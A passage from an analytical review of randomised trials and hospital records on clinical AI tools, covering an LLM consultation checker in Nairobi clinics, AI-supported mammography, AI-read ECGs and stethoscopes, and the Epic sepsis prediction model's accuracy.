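At first, officers with the tool ended 35% to 40% of visits with a red alert unresolved, about the same as officers who couldn't see the alerts. In March, Penda began weekly coaching, appointed an enthusiastic colleague in each clinic to help others, and showed officers how their own rate of unresolved alerts compared with their peers'. The rate fell to 20% among officers with the tool and stayed at 40% among those without it. Treatment errors were 4% lower with the tool in the first month and 13% lower afterwards. Korom and colleagues credit the coaching, but Penda had also made the software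 faster and more reliable during the first month, and the intervals for the two periods overlap.

OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study, selected the physician raters and took part in the analysis and reporting. Seven of the 18 authors worked at OpenAI and ten at Penda. Blinding the raters to the groups protects the main comparison from any wish to see the tool succeed, but the researchers still weren't independent of the product.

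### The 2026 trial

The global health nonprofit PATH (2025) announced a randomised trial of the tool in March 2025, before the first study's results were out. The Gates Foundation funded the trial. OpenAI gave Penda computing credits and technical advice for developing the tool but had no role in designing or analysing the trial. Two of the trial's authors held stock options in Penda.

In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (2026), Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues randomly assigned 103 clinical officers to work with the tool (52) or without it (51). They enrolled 9,691 patients between April 22 and July 16, 2025, and telephoned them 3 and 14 days after the visit. The callers did not know which group a patient was in.

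The main outcome was treatment failure within 14 days. Failure included returning with unresolved symptoms, an unplanned move to a hospital or emergency department, and harm or a safety problem such as a missed diagnosis, an inappropriate prescription or death. Two family physicians independently judged each possible failure without knowing the patient's group.

Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients with the tool (2.2%) and 94 of 4,654 without it (2.0%). After adjustment for differences between clinics and officers, the odds of failure were lower with the tool (odds ratio 0.77, 95% confidence interval 0.55 to 1.08), but neither the raw nor the adjusted result shows a clear effect.

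### How adjustment can reverse a result

One of the two figures can show a benefit from the tool and the other a harm if the tool's patients came disproportionately from clinics where treatment fails more often. In this invented example, the tool reduces failures by a fifth in both clinics.

| | Patients without the tool | Failures | Patients with the tool | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic A | 3,000 | 30 (1.0%) | 1,000 | 8 (0.8%) |
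| Clinic B | 1,000 | 40 (4.0%) | 3,000 | 96 (3.2%) |
| Both clinics | 4,000 | 70 (1.8%) | 4,000 | 104 (2.6%) |

The tool looks harmful in the bottom row only because three-quarters of the patients it was used for attended clinic B, where failures were common with or without it. Comparing patients within each clinic removes the distortion.

The two groups in the real trial were also spread very unevenly across clinics. The Pipeline clinic contributed 585 patients without the tool and 90 with it, Kawangware 24 and 329, and Zimmerman 401 and 1,088. The 2025 study divided the officers equally within each clinic, but the trial appears to have randomised them across the whole network. Some officers also see far more patients than others, so one busy officer whose patients often return can shift the raw total. The statistical model in effect compares officers in the same clinic and limits the influence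 of any one of them.

The adjusted figure is therefore the better estimate. The 23% decrease in treatment failures that NPR reported is this adjusted figure, since the raw count of failures was higher with the tool. Agweyu and colleagues add that the estimates for 14 of the 16 clinics favoured the tool. This is weaker support than it seems, because the clinics averaged only 12 failures each and the researchers' method pulls uncertain clinic results towards the overall average.

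The trial lost contact with 61 patients in the group with the tool and 29 in the other group, about 1% of the total. Each group had only around 100 failures, so the missing patients could affect the result if many of them had become sicker and gone elsewhere.

### Notes, alerts and costs

The officers' notes were better with the tool. A panel of Kenyan family physicians rated 2,000 visits. They did not know which officers had used AI, according to the University of Birmingham's *AI clinical support tool improved clinician decisions in real-world primary care trial* (2026). With the tool, the odds of a higher rating were 1.74 times as high for the diagnosis (1.28 to 2.36) and 1.71 times as high for the treatment plan. These ratios compare ratings on a five-point scale, so they don't mean that officers with the tool got 74% more diagnoses right.

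The panel also examined 1,000 red alerts. It judged the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and at least somewhat unsafe or inappropriate in 4%. Officers followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the officer's response unjustified in 71.6% of cases. In at least 289 of those 716 cases, the officer had followed part of the advice, since officers followed it fully or not at all in only 427 cases.

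Using GPT-4o cost an average of $0.04 per patient. Spending on antibiotics was $3.71 per patient with the tool and $3.85 without it, an adjusted saving of $0.15 (0.04 to 0.25). The saving probably came from cheaper drugs, since officers prescribed antibiotics to feverish patients about as often in both groups. On these figures, the tool saves more on antibiotics than the model costs to use. However, the $0.04 excludes software development, training and maintenance. The researchers also did not decide to compare drug spending until after the trial had ended, and they compared it for several kinds of medicine.

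The group with the tool had 14 deaths or hospital admissions, and the other group had 17. An independent review attributed none of the trial's serious events to the tool. The trial was too small to rule out rare harms.

### Better notes and better care

| | 2025 study | 2026 trial |
|---|---|---|
| Officers | 106 | 103 |
| Size | 39,849 visits | 9,691 patients |
| Encouragement to use the advice | Coaching and individual scores | No additional incentives |
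| Ratings of diagnoses, from notes | 16% fewer errors | Odds of a higher rating 1.74 times as high |
| Share of patients followed up | 39% | 99% |
| Patients' health, with and without the tool | 3.8% and 4.3% not feeling better | 2.2% and 2.0% with treatment failure |

Both studies found better process outcomes but no clear improvement in patient outcomes. One possible reason is that the process measures exaggerate the improvement in care. Reviewers in both studies relied on the officers' notes, and AI Consult prompts officers to fill gaps in those notes. An officer could therefore get a higher rating by writing more, without treating the patient any differently. By the end of the 2025 study, the median clinical note was 600 characters long with the tool and 490 without it. The largest reduction in errors was in history-taking, where a reviewer can't tell whether the officer didn't ask a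 question or just didn't write down the answer.

The measured benefits were larger when LLMs, rather than physicians, rated the notes. GPT-4.1's ratings of the 2025 notes showed 22% fewer treatment errors with the tool, while physicians' ratings showed 13% fewer. Korom and colleagues acknowledge that officers may have learned to write notes that LLMs rate highly, since an LLM was checking their work.

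Better notes can't fully explain the 2025 results, because the physicians also found fewer inappropriate medicines, and a prescription in the record is an order the officer actually made. But although officers with the tool earned better ratings for their treatment plans, the trial's counts of specific decisions did not clearly show better care for two common problems. Officers with the tool newly diagnosed high blood pressure in 4.7% of the adults assessed, compared with 5.5% without it. They gave correct antibiotic treatment, which includes withholding antibiotics, to 42% of feverish patients, compared with 46%. Neither difference was significant, and the antibiotic comparison included only 315 patients, so it could have missed a moderate benefit.

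Researchers can avoid this dependence on notes by examining the patients directly. Abaluck, Pless and colleagues did this in Nigeria, using laboratory tests and physicians at the clinics, in *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?* (2026).

### Whether the trial could have detected a benefit

The trial was designed to detect a halving of treatment failures, from 2% to 1%, an ambitious target for a tool that had reduced diagnostic errors by 16%. The confidence interval makes a halving unlikely but does not rule out a smaller benefit. A rough calculation using the trial's own assumptions about statistical power suggests that detecting a fall from 2.0% to 1.5% would take 40,000 to 50,000 patients. Agweyu and colleagues estimate that detecting modest differences in rarer events, such as deaths and hospital admissions, would take more than 100,000.

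The 2025 results would also predict a modest benefit. The tool appeared to prevent about 55 diagnostic errors per 1,000 visits. Most people who visit these clinics have infections, many of which clear up regardless of the diagnosis. If one in ten of the prevented errors would have led to treatment failure, the tool would prevent five or six failures per 1,000 patients. The trial's adjusted estimate was five fewer failures per 1,000, with an interval from 13 fewer to one more. The two studies are therefore compatible, although the trial's result is also compatible with no benefit.

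Fourteen days is also too short to show the benefits of treating high blood pressure or diabetes. Counting patients who return with symptoms could also make good care look worse. In the 2025 study, 7.9% of patients who had received an inappropriate medicine sought care elsewhere, compared with 12.3% of those who had received only appropriate ones, apparently because some patients wanted a drug they didn't need. If an officer rightly refuses an antibiotic, the patient may return a few days later, and that visit could count as a failure in the trial.

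Agweyu and colleagues suggest that Penda's high standards left little room for improvement. This is plausible for treatment failure, which was already rare, but less convincing for the quality of decisions, since raters in the 2025 study found errors in about a third of diagnoses made without the tool. Clinics with weaker supervision might gain more, but they might also lack the medicines, tests and reliable computers that officers need to act on the advice.

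The officers without the tool may also have learned from using it earlier. The trial began four days after the first study ended, in largely the same clinics, and officers had been able to use the earlier version throughout 2024. In the 2025 study, the share of visits in which the first check came back red fell from 45% to 35% among officers with the tool, which suggests they were learning to avoid the mistakes it flagged, or at least to avoid the alerts. If some of them then joined the trial's control group, they would have brought those habits and narrowed the difference between the two groups.

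### Unheeded advice and an older model

Officers' responses to the red alerts are probably an important reason for the weak effect. The trial tested the tool as a clinic might ordinarily use it, without extra incentives to follow its advice. In the first month of the 2025 study, before Penda began coaching officers, the tool had no clear effect on treatment errors. A trial that randomly assigned clinics to use the tool with or without coaching could measure how much the coaching adds. The cost of coaching would then need to be compared with the $0.04 for the model.

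A newer model might help but would not solve this problem by itself. Penda chose GPT-4o partly for its speed, because advice is of little use if it arrives after the officer has moved on. OpenAI's *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025) reports that scores on HealthBench, the company's test of health questions, doubled between GPT-4o and the later o3. But the panel approved of 92% of the red alerts it reviewed, so a newer model had limited room to make those alerts more accurate.

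The review of red alerts could not show what the model had missed. In three safety reports from the 2025 study, AI Consult failed to suggest a safer course. One patient, in the first three months of pregnancy, received a medicine that is unsafe at that stage. A stronger model might miss less and raise fewer unhelpful alerts. Njeri told NPR that about half of the recommendations are helpful and the rest are seldom wrong.

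## Other randomised trials with real patients

The Nairobi tool checked consultations about any complaint. Many earlier trials tested software with a narrower purpose, such as advising doctors which tests to order. In *Can computerized clinical decision support systems improve practitioners' diagnostic test ordering behavior?*, Roshanov, You and colleagues (2011) reviewed 35 randomised trials of such systems. They counted 18 of the 33 systems with usable results as effective, meaning that at least half of the relevant measures of test ordering improved significantly. The 18 included five of the six systems that recommended tests to help diagnose a new condition, but only six of the 17 that prompted doctors to monitor a known disease. All four systems meant to cut unnecessary testing did so.

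The number of successful trials doesn't show how large the improvements were, and they may have been small. An earlier analysis cited by Roshanov and colleagues found that reminders improved doctors' adherence to advice on test ordering by a median of only 3.8%. In 29 of the 35 trials, at least one author had helped to develop the system, and the reviewers suspected that some unfavourable results had gone unpublished. Doctors' own impressions were also a poor guide to whether a system worked. In the one diagnostic trial that failed, which tested reminders about HIV screening, 78% of users thought the system had affected their ordering.

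Roshanov and colleagues left patients' health out of their review because treatment affects it more directly than a test does. Trials had also seldom measured it. In *Effects of Computerized Decision Support Systems on Practitioner Performance and Patient Outcomes*, Kruse and Ehrbar (2020) note that only 14 of the 65 studies in a 1998 review of decision support discussed patient outcomes, and that reviews in 2005 and 2011 were still inconclusive about them. Kruse and Ehrbar counted positive outcomes in 22 of 36 articles, but they defined these very loosely, including patients being pleased with a tool and even a study in which more patients had controlled blood pressure at clinics whose software lacked some functions.

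### Sorting mammograms by risk

Breast screening allows a stricter test, because a biopsy settles whether a woman has cancer and cancer registries record the tumours that screening missed. European guidelines recommend that two radiologists read every mammogram. The Swedish MASAI trial tested whether AI could replace much of the second reading without missing more cancers. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women at four sites to standard double reading or AI-supported reading (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025, *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer*).

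In the AI group, a program called Transpara gave each examination a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the examinations that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists could see the score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the program also marked suspicious areas, which the radiologists were supposed to reveal only at the end of their own reading. For roughly the highest-scoring 1% of examinations, the radiologists were instructed to recall the woman for further tests unless the finding was an obvious false alarm.

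Hernström and colleagues wanted the scores to influence the radiologists. Knowing that cancer is rare in low-scoring scans should lead radiologists to raise fewer false alarms on them, and knowing that it is common in high-scoring scans should help them miss fewer cancers. The experiments with wrong advice show the risk of this approach. If a scan with cancer gets a low score, only one radiologist reads it, and that radiologist expects to find nothing.

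| | AI-supported reading | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Women screened | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Women recalled | 1,110 | 1,027 |
| Recalled women without cancer | 772 | 765 |
| Share of recalled women with cancer | 30.5% | 25.5% |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |

The cancer detection rate was 29% higher with AI (ratio 1.29, 95% confidence interval 1.09 to 1.51), and radiologists did 44% fewer readings. The recall rate was 8% higher, which could be due to chance (ratio 1.08, 0.99 to 1.17), and nearly all of the additional women recalled had cancer. Radiologists recalled only 39% of the women in the highest-scoring group, so they did not simply follow the software.

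The true gain in detection may be smaller than 29%. Two earlier studies, in Sweden and Hungary, compared AI-supported and standard reading of the same women's scans and found 4% to 5% more cancers with AI. In MASAI, the increase was 20% among the first 80,000 women. Hernström and colleagues suggest that the radiologists learned to work with the program and came to trust it, and that their way of using it was better than in the earlier studies. Chance could also explain part of the difference, because the interval is wide.

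### Cancers that appear between screenings

Finding more breast cancers doesn't necessarily help women, because some grow so slowly that they would never cause harm. Finding one of these is called overdiagnosis, and the woman then has surgery or other treatment without any benefit. Doctors can't tell which individual cancers are harmless, so researchers have to look for overdiagnosis by comparing groups of women.

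Interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening result and before the next screening, help with this comparison. They are often found because the woman has noticed symptoms. There should be fewer of them if AI finds dangerous cancers early, but their number will stay the same if the extra cancers it finds at screening are all harmless.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) reports MASAI's final result. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it, a ratio of 0.88 (0.65 to 1.18). The researchers designed the trial to show that AI-supported reading was not worse by more than 20%, and it succeeded, since the upper limit of the interval is an 18% increase. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast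 cancers* (2026) presents the difference as a 12% reduction, but the data are also compatible with an increase, so the trial did not show that AI prevents interval cancers.

The claim in ecancer's title has a similar weakness. The AI group had 43 interval cancers of the more aggressive subtypes, compared with 59 in the other group. A simple calculation from those counts gives a ratio of 0.73 (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 1.08), so the difference could be due to chance. Gommers and colleagues describe these differences without testing them statistically.

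The raw counts don't show whether AI led to overdiagnosis. With AI, radiologists found 76 more cancers at screening, but only 11 fewer appeared in the interval (82 compared with 93). The AI group therefore had 65 more cancers in total (420 compared with 355), although randomisation had made the two groups very similar. Some of the 65 may be cancers that would have caused symptoms more than two years later, which screening is meant to find early. Others may be harmless. The AI group may also, by chance, have had slightly more cancers at the start.

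Sensitivity rose from 73.8% to 80.5%, but this increase can't distinguish between these explanations. Finding harmless cancers also raises sensitivity, because each one counts as a cancer that screening caught. If the AI had found 65 additional harmless cancers and prevented no interval cancers, sensitivity would still have risen to 78%.

The types of cancer found are somewhat reassuring. Radiologists found three low-grade in situ cancers, the early growths most likely to be harmless, in each group. They found 16 triple-negative cancers, an aggressive type, with AI and six without it. But the clearest increase among invasive cancers was in grade I, the least aggressive grade, with 100 found with AI and 67 without. The difference in grade III cancers was smaller, at 35 and 29. Following the same women through later screening rounds would give a better indication of overdiagnosis. If the extra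 cancers were early versions of dangerous ones, the total in the group without AI should gradually catch up. If the gap remains, much of it is probably overdiagnosis.

The trial may already persuade a clinic that is short of radiologists, since AI-supported reading took little more than half the work and did about as well on interval cancers. Results from later screening rounds are needed to judge whether AI saves lives.

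### Electrocardiograms that reveal a weak heart

An electrocardiogram (ECG) is a cheap, routine recording of the heart's electrical activity. Doctors can't reliably tell from an ECG how well the heart pumps, so for that they need an ultrasound scan called an echocardiogram. The scan measures the ejection fraction, which is the share of blood in the main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. A low ejection fraction is treatable but often goes unnoticed. AI can detect signs of it in an ordinary ECG and suggest who should have the scan.

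The American EAGLE trial tested AI screening of ECGs for low ejection fraction with 120 primary care teams and 22,641 adults who were having an ECG anyway and had no known heart failure. According to *Provider Perspectives on Artificial Intelligence–Guided Screening for Low Ejection Fraction*, a positive result triggered an email suggesting an echocardiogram, and clinicians received further emails if they neither ordered one nor gave a reason. According to *Artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiograms for identification of patients with low ejection fraction* (2021), 2.1% of patients whose teams received the AI results had a new diagnosis of low ejection fraction within 90 days, compared with 1.6% of the others. The odds ratio was 1.32 (95% confidence interval 1.01 to 1.61). The lower limit looks like an error, since the published p value of 0.007 implies about 1.08.

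The software flagged 6% of patients. Among these, 38.1% had an echocardiogram when clinicians did not see the result and 49.6% when they did. New diagnoses in this group rose from 14.5% to 19.5%. The total number of scans hardly changed because so few patients were flagged.

In *Artificial intelligence-assisted diagnosis and prognostication in low ejection fraction using electrocardiograms*, Tsai, Lin and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment with 13,631 patients in a Taiwanese hospital whose doctors were not heart specialists. The doctor received an on-screen alert when a patient was at high risk. New diagnoses within 30 days rose from 1.1% to 1.5% (hazard ratio 1.50, 1.11 to 2.03).

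In this trial, the alerts did not lead to more scans, even among flagged patients. Doctors ordered echocardiograms for 231 of the 629 flagged patients when they saw the alert, and for 248 of 583 when they did not. Yet the scans found low ejection fraction in 79 patients in the alert group and 50 in the control group. Tsai and colleagues suggest that doctors who saw the alerts were better at choosing whom to scan. They also found that flagged patients saw a heart specialist more often when the alert was visible (29.3% compared with 23.5%), but they chose to check this only after seeing the data, and some of the difference may be chance.

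Ahmed, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence‐Enabled Electrocardiogram Screening for Detection of Low Ejection Fraction*, combined these two trials with one among pregnant women and new mothers in Nigeria. Clinicians with AI made 36% more new diagnoses (risk ratio 1.36, 1.12 to 1.64), or about one more for every 204 people screened. The reviewers rate the certainty of this evidence as high in the text but low in a table, partly because clinicians knew which patients had the AI. The lower rating is more sensible. The reviewers also could not obtain the full text of 15 possibly relevant articles.

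The Nigerian trial adds little to the case for the software. *Artificial intelligence in early heart failure detection* reports that an AI stethoscope doubled the detection of pregnancy-related heart weakness in that trial. But the trial's rules gave every woman in the AI group an echocardiogram at the start, as Ahmed and colleagues point out, and scanning everyone finds more disease with or without AI.

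### Having the tool and being examined with it

*Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)* (Kelshiker, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2026) reports a British trial of an AI stethoscope in 205 general practices. The device records 15 seconds of heart sounds and a simple ECG, and three algorithms then give a yes-or-no answer for weak pumping, atrial fibrillation (a common irregular heartbeat) and valve disease. In the trial, 96 practices with 701,933 registered patients received the device and training, and 109 practices with 851,242 patients carried on as usual. Clinicians chose when to use the stethoscope.

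After 12 months, the rate of new heart failure diagnoses was no higher in the practices with the device (rate ratio 0.94, 0.86 to 1.02). Hinze, in *Use of AI-enabled stethoscopes in primary care examined*, reports that diagnoses of atrial fibrillation and valve disease did not increase significantly either. These are intention-to-treat results, which compare everyone assigned to each group whether or not a clinician used the device on them.

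The results were very different in a per-protocol comparison, which included only patients who were actually examined with the device and similar patients from the other practices.

| New diagnoses | Examined patients compared with matched patients (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Heart failure | 2.33 times as many (1.28 to 4.26) |
| Atrial fibrillation | 3.45 times as many (2.24 to 5.32) |
| Valve disease | 1.92 times as many (1.09 to 3.40) |

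British newspapers and broadcasters reported these ratios as a success in August 2025, after a conference presentation and before the full paper appeared. In StatsChat's *Waiting for the details* (2026), the biostatistician Thomas Lumley explains why they are much weaker evidence. The trial randomly assigned the device to practices, but clinicians chose which patients to examine with it. Doctors listen to the hearts of patients who are breathless or have swollen ankles, and these patients are more likely to have heart failure whatever device the doctor uses. The researchers matched patients using their records, which may not include the doctor's reason for using a stethoscope. They could also link only about half of the examined patients to their records.

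A rough calculation suggests that the per-protocol ratio for heart failure is too high. The practices recorded 12,725 examinations, so at most one registered patient in 55 was examined. If those patients had three times the average risk of a heart failure diagnosis, and the device multiplied their diagnoses by 2.33, the practices' total heart failure diagnoses would have risen by about 7%. The intention-to-treat interval excludes any rise above 2%. A ratio near 1.28, the bottom of the per-protocol interval, would have added only about 1.5%, which is compatible with both results. The device may therefore help somewhat when clinicians use it, but the trial can't establish that.

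Use of the stethoscope was low. Pillay reports in *The Algorithm Is Not Enough!* that nearly 40% of practices had stopped using it by the twelfth month, and that five practices made 34% of all recordings. Clinicians had to type the results into the patient's record, and they ranked a link to the record above payment as a way to increase use.

In MASAI, by contrast, the two kinds of analysis would give almost the same result, because the software scored all but 0.7% of the examinations in the AI group. The researchers still counted the women with unscored examinations as part of that group.

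### What the successful tools share

In MASAI and the two large ECG trials, the software had one narrow task, and a biopsy or an echocardiogram could show whether its result was right. A positive result pointed to one next step, a recall or a scan. The software also ran on every examination, so nobody had to remember to use it.

TRICORDER fits this pattern, because its stethoscope had most of the same advantages but clinicians had to take the initiative to use it. The stethoscope addressed narrow questions, an echocardiogram could confirm heart failure, and the trial's protocol, *Triple cardiovascular disease detection with an artificial intelligence-enabled stethoscope (TRICORDER)*, describes a clinical guideline to support its use. Pillay draws the same contrast with EAGLE and describes uptake there as nearly complete. That description fits the software but not the doctors' response, since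 half of the flagged patients still had no echocardiogram.

The older trials show that these features are not enough. The failed HIV reminders concerned a single disease with a reliable test and an obvious next step. Most of the reminders to monitor known diseases, such as checking the blood sugar or eyes of a patient with diabetes, also had a narrow aim, and 11 of those 17 systems had no clear effect. One likely reason is that doctors already know what they are being reminded of, whereas an AI reading of an ECG gives them information about the patient that they could not have seen themselves.

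An LLM that comments on whole consultations has few of these advantages. The Nairobi tool ran automatically, but its questions were broad, its advice called for many different actions, and often no test could show whether the tool or the officer was right. It still improved the ratings of officers' diagnoses, so a broad tool can change what clinicians record. Every patient in Google's clinic study used its history-taking chatbot, so the study can't show whether an LLM makes diagnosis more accurate. According to Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026), the supervising physicians stepped in to correct or supplement up to six conversations, but none met the study's criteria for a safety stop.

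The pattern comes from a handful of trials that differ in country, disease and outcome, and common features are easy to find once the results are known. A direct test would randomly assign clinics to run the same algorithm either on every patient or only when a clinician asks for it.

Even the successful trials mainly changed who received a diagnosis. *Artificial intelligence–enabled electrocardiography for assessment of left ventricular systolic dysfunction* notes that neither of the large ECG trials was designed to show a benefit to patients. In Taiwan, 4.3% of patients died within 30 days with the alerts and 4.5% without them (hazard ratio 1.00, 0.84 to 1.17), but treatment for a weak heart would have had little time to work. Suppose EAGLE's software led to five more diagnoses per 1,000 patients, and treatment kept one in ten of those newly diagnosed out of hospital. The software would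 then prevent one admission per 2,000 patients, or about six in EAGLE's AI group, far too few for the trial to detect.

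## Records of deployed systems in hospitals

Hospitals can use diagnostic software without a randomised trial, and its failures may then become apparent only when someone reviews the records. The best-documented case is the Epic Sepsis Model, which hundreds of American hospitals installed before independent researchers had properly tested it.

### What the Epic Sepsis Model does

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages organs. It accounts for a third of hospital deaths in the United States, according to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors’ suspicions* (2024). Early treatment saves lives, but the early symptoms are vague, and doctors often can't tell which patients with an infection will become gravely ill.

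Epic Systems makes electronic health records that cover about half of American patients. In 2018 it released its sepsis model as part of these records. Every 15 or 20 minutes, the model gives each patient a score from 0 to 100, based on vital signs, laboratory results, diagnoses, medication orders and other entries in the record. The model is a logistic regression, a formula that multiplies each entry by a weight and adds up the results. A score at or above a threshold chosen by the hospital triggers an alert. Epic suggests a threshold between 5 and 8.

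Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The company used billing codes to label which patients had sepsis, and dated its onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan objects to both choices in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, because hospitals bill differently and a model trained this way learns to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognise, at the time they recognise it.

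Epic told customers that the model's area under the curve (AUC) was between 0.76 and 0.83. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen patient who developed sepsis has a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who didn't. Random scores would give an AUC of 0.5, and perfect ranking would give 1. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms at every possible threshold, so the AUC doesn't depend on the threshold a hospital picks.

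### The Michigan test and Epic's reply

Singh and colleagues carried out an external validation, a test on patients from hospitals that did not supply the training data. They examined 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan in 2018 and 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them, by a definition close to the federal government's.

The model's AUC was 0.63. At a threshold of 6, it flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, 843 of which involved sepsis. Its sensitivity was 33% and its positive predictive value was 12%. Clinicians would have needed to evaluate about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. If they had reassessed patients every time the score crossed the threshold, looking for sepsis in the next four hours, they would have needed 109 evaluations per case, according to Healthcare Innovation.

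Many of the 843 sepsis patients the model flagged were already receiving treatment. Only 183 had not received antibiotics by three hours after sepsis began, so the model flagged about 38 patients, including those without sepsis, for each one whose treatment was late. About 40% of the 1,709 sepsis patients it failed to flag were also treated late, so it caught about one in five of the roughly 870 late cases.

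Jercich reports Epic's reply in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. The company called the researchers' set-up hypothetical and said their low threshold would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, while a higher one would suit doctors and nurses on the wards. Epic also argued that the 183 patients were the ones the model was meant for, since clinicians might otherwise have missed them.

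The last point is fair, though an alert helps such a patient only if it comes early enough and someone acts on it. The argument about the threshold is weaker. Michigan's committee had chosen a threshold of 6 for the hospital's alerts, which is within Epic's recommended range. Raising it would have reduced false alarms but missed more cases, when the model was already missing two-thirds of them. It also would not have improved the AUC, which does not depend on the threshold. Singh accepted that Epic's figures were correct for Epic's definition of sepsis, and attributed the gap to the different definitions.

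### Predictions that follow the doctor's suspicion

Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) showed in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* how much the timing of the scores matters. They calculated the original model's accuracy three times on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, each time discarding more of the later scores.

| Scores included | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
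|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before any order that suggested sepsis | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The orders in the last row were for antibiotics, intravenous fluids, blood cultures or a lactate blood test, which doctors use when they suspect sepsis. In 85% of the hospitalisations with sepsis, clinicians had placed at least one such order before the patient met the formal criteria. The model uses antibiotics as an input, so it can raise a patient's score because a doctor has already begun treatment, which Kamran and colleagues call label leakage.

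Sepsis occurred in 4.9% of these hospitalisations, so a positive predictive value of 5% means that an alert before a doctor acted gave almost no information about whether the patient would develop sepsis.

Leakage doesn't explain the whole drop, because the record also contains fewer test results earlier in a stay. To allow for this, the researchers built a simple comparison model that used vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits but no doctors' orders. When they discarded scores made after the first suggestive order, its AUC fell from 0.60 to 0.51, while the Epic model's fell from 0.62 to 0.47. The difference between the two drops roughly indicates how much the Epic model's performance depended on doctors' orders.

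*External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) later found a similar problem with timing in two county emergency departments in Houston. The original model gave an alert at some point in 41% of encounters with sepsis, but its sensitivity within a six-hour window was 14.7%.

### The revised model

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. It replaces the single formula with a large set of decision trees, and a hospital can retrain it on its own past patients. The new version also defines sepsis using Sepsis-3, an international definition based on suspected infection and failing organs, instead of billing codes, as Becker’s Hospital Review's *Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm* reports. By August 2025, 95 health care organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used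 the old one.

In *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026) tested the updated model in 227,091 encounters at four health systems, all of which had retrained it. To compare results across the health systems, the researchers set the model's threshold at each one to give a sensitivity of 60%.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory (Atlanta) | MetroHealth (Cleveland) |
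|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold for 60% sensitivity | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Positive predictive value | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
| Alerts per case of sepsis within 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |
| Sepsis cases excluded for lack of an early blood count | 30% | 15% | 10% | 20% |

The new version is clearly better than the old one, which had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.84 and positive predictive values of 7% to 14% on the same patients. The new version's AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only scores from before clinicians showed signs of suspecting sepsis, so it depends much less on clinicians' orders.

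The last row of the table shows a serious limitation. The new model's scores are unreliable in the first hour unless a blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who met the criteria for sepsis in that hour but had no blood count. If these patients counted as missed, the sensitivity at Michigan would be about 42% instead of 60%. Other misses go uncounted because, under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having sepsis only if someone ordered cultures and antibiotics. A case that both the doctors and the model overlooked would therefore count as a correct negative.

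The high AUCs are also partly due to easy cases. Most of the encounters at MetroHealth were short emergency visits, and a model's AUC rises each time it ranks a patient with a sprained ankle below one with pneumonia. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured this effect in 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Massachusetts. The AUC was 0.89 overall but 0.75 among patients admitted from the emergency department, for whom a warning matters most.

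The results also depended on the definition of sepsis. In the same encounters, Dutta and colleagues counted 5,832 cases under Sepsis-3, 3,881 under a public health definition and 2,366 under the one used for hospital quality reporting. A hospital that tests the model under one definition and reports its quality under another could reach different conclusions about the model.

### Why accuracy changes between hospitals and over time

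The accuracy of Epic's original sepsis model varies between hospitals. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a study of the model in more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. The model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common, possibly because sepsis is harder to distinguish in people who are already very sick. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* reports a pooled AUC of 0.65 for the model but attributes 99.7% of the variation between sites to real differences rather than chance. The pooled figure is therefore a poor guide to the model's accuracy at any one hospital.

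A hospital's patients can also change. *Defining Replicability of Prediction Rules* (2023) recounts that the University of Michigan's hospital turned off its sepsis alerts in April 2020 because COVID-19 patients were triggering so many false ones. Fever, a sign of sepsis, had a different meaning in these patients. But Kamran and colleagues cite evidence that the model ranked patients by sepsis risk about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19. If so, its scores had risen across the board, and raising the alert threshold might have been enough. The hospital later resumed the alerts, using the original model until the revised one replaced it in late 2024.

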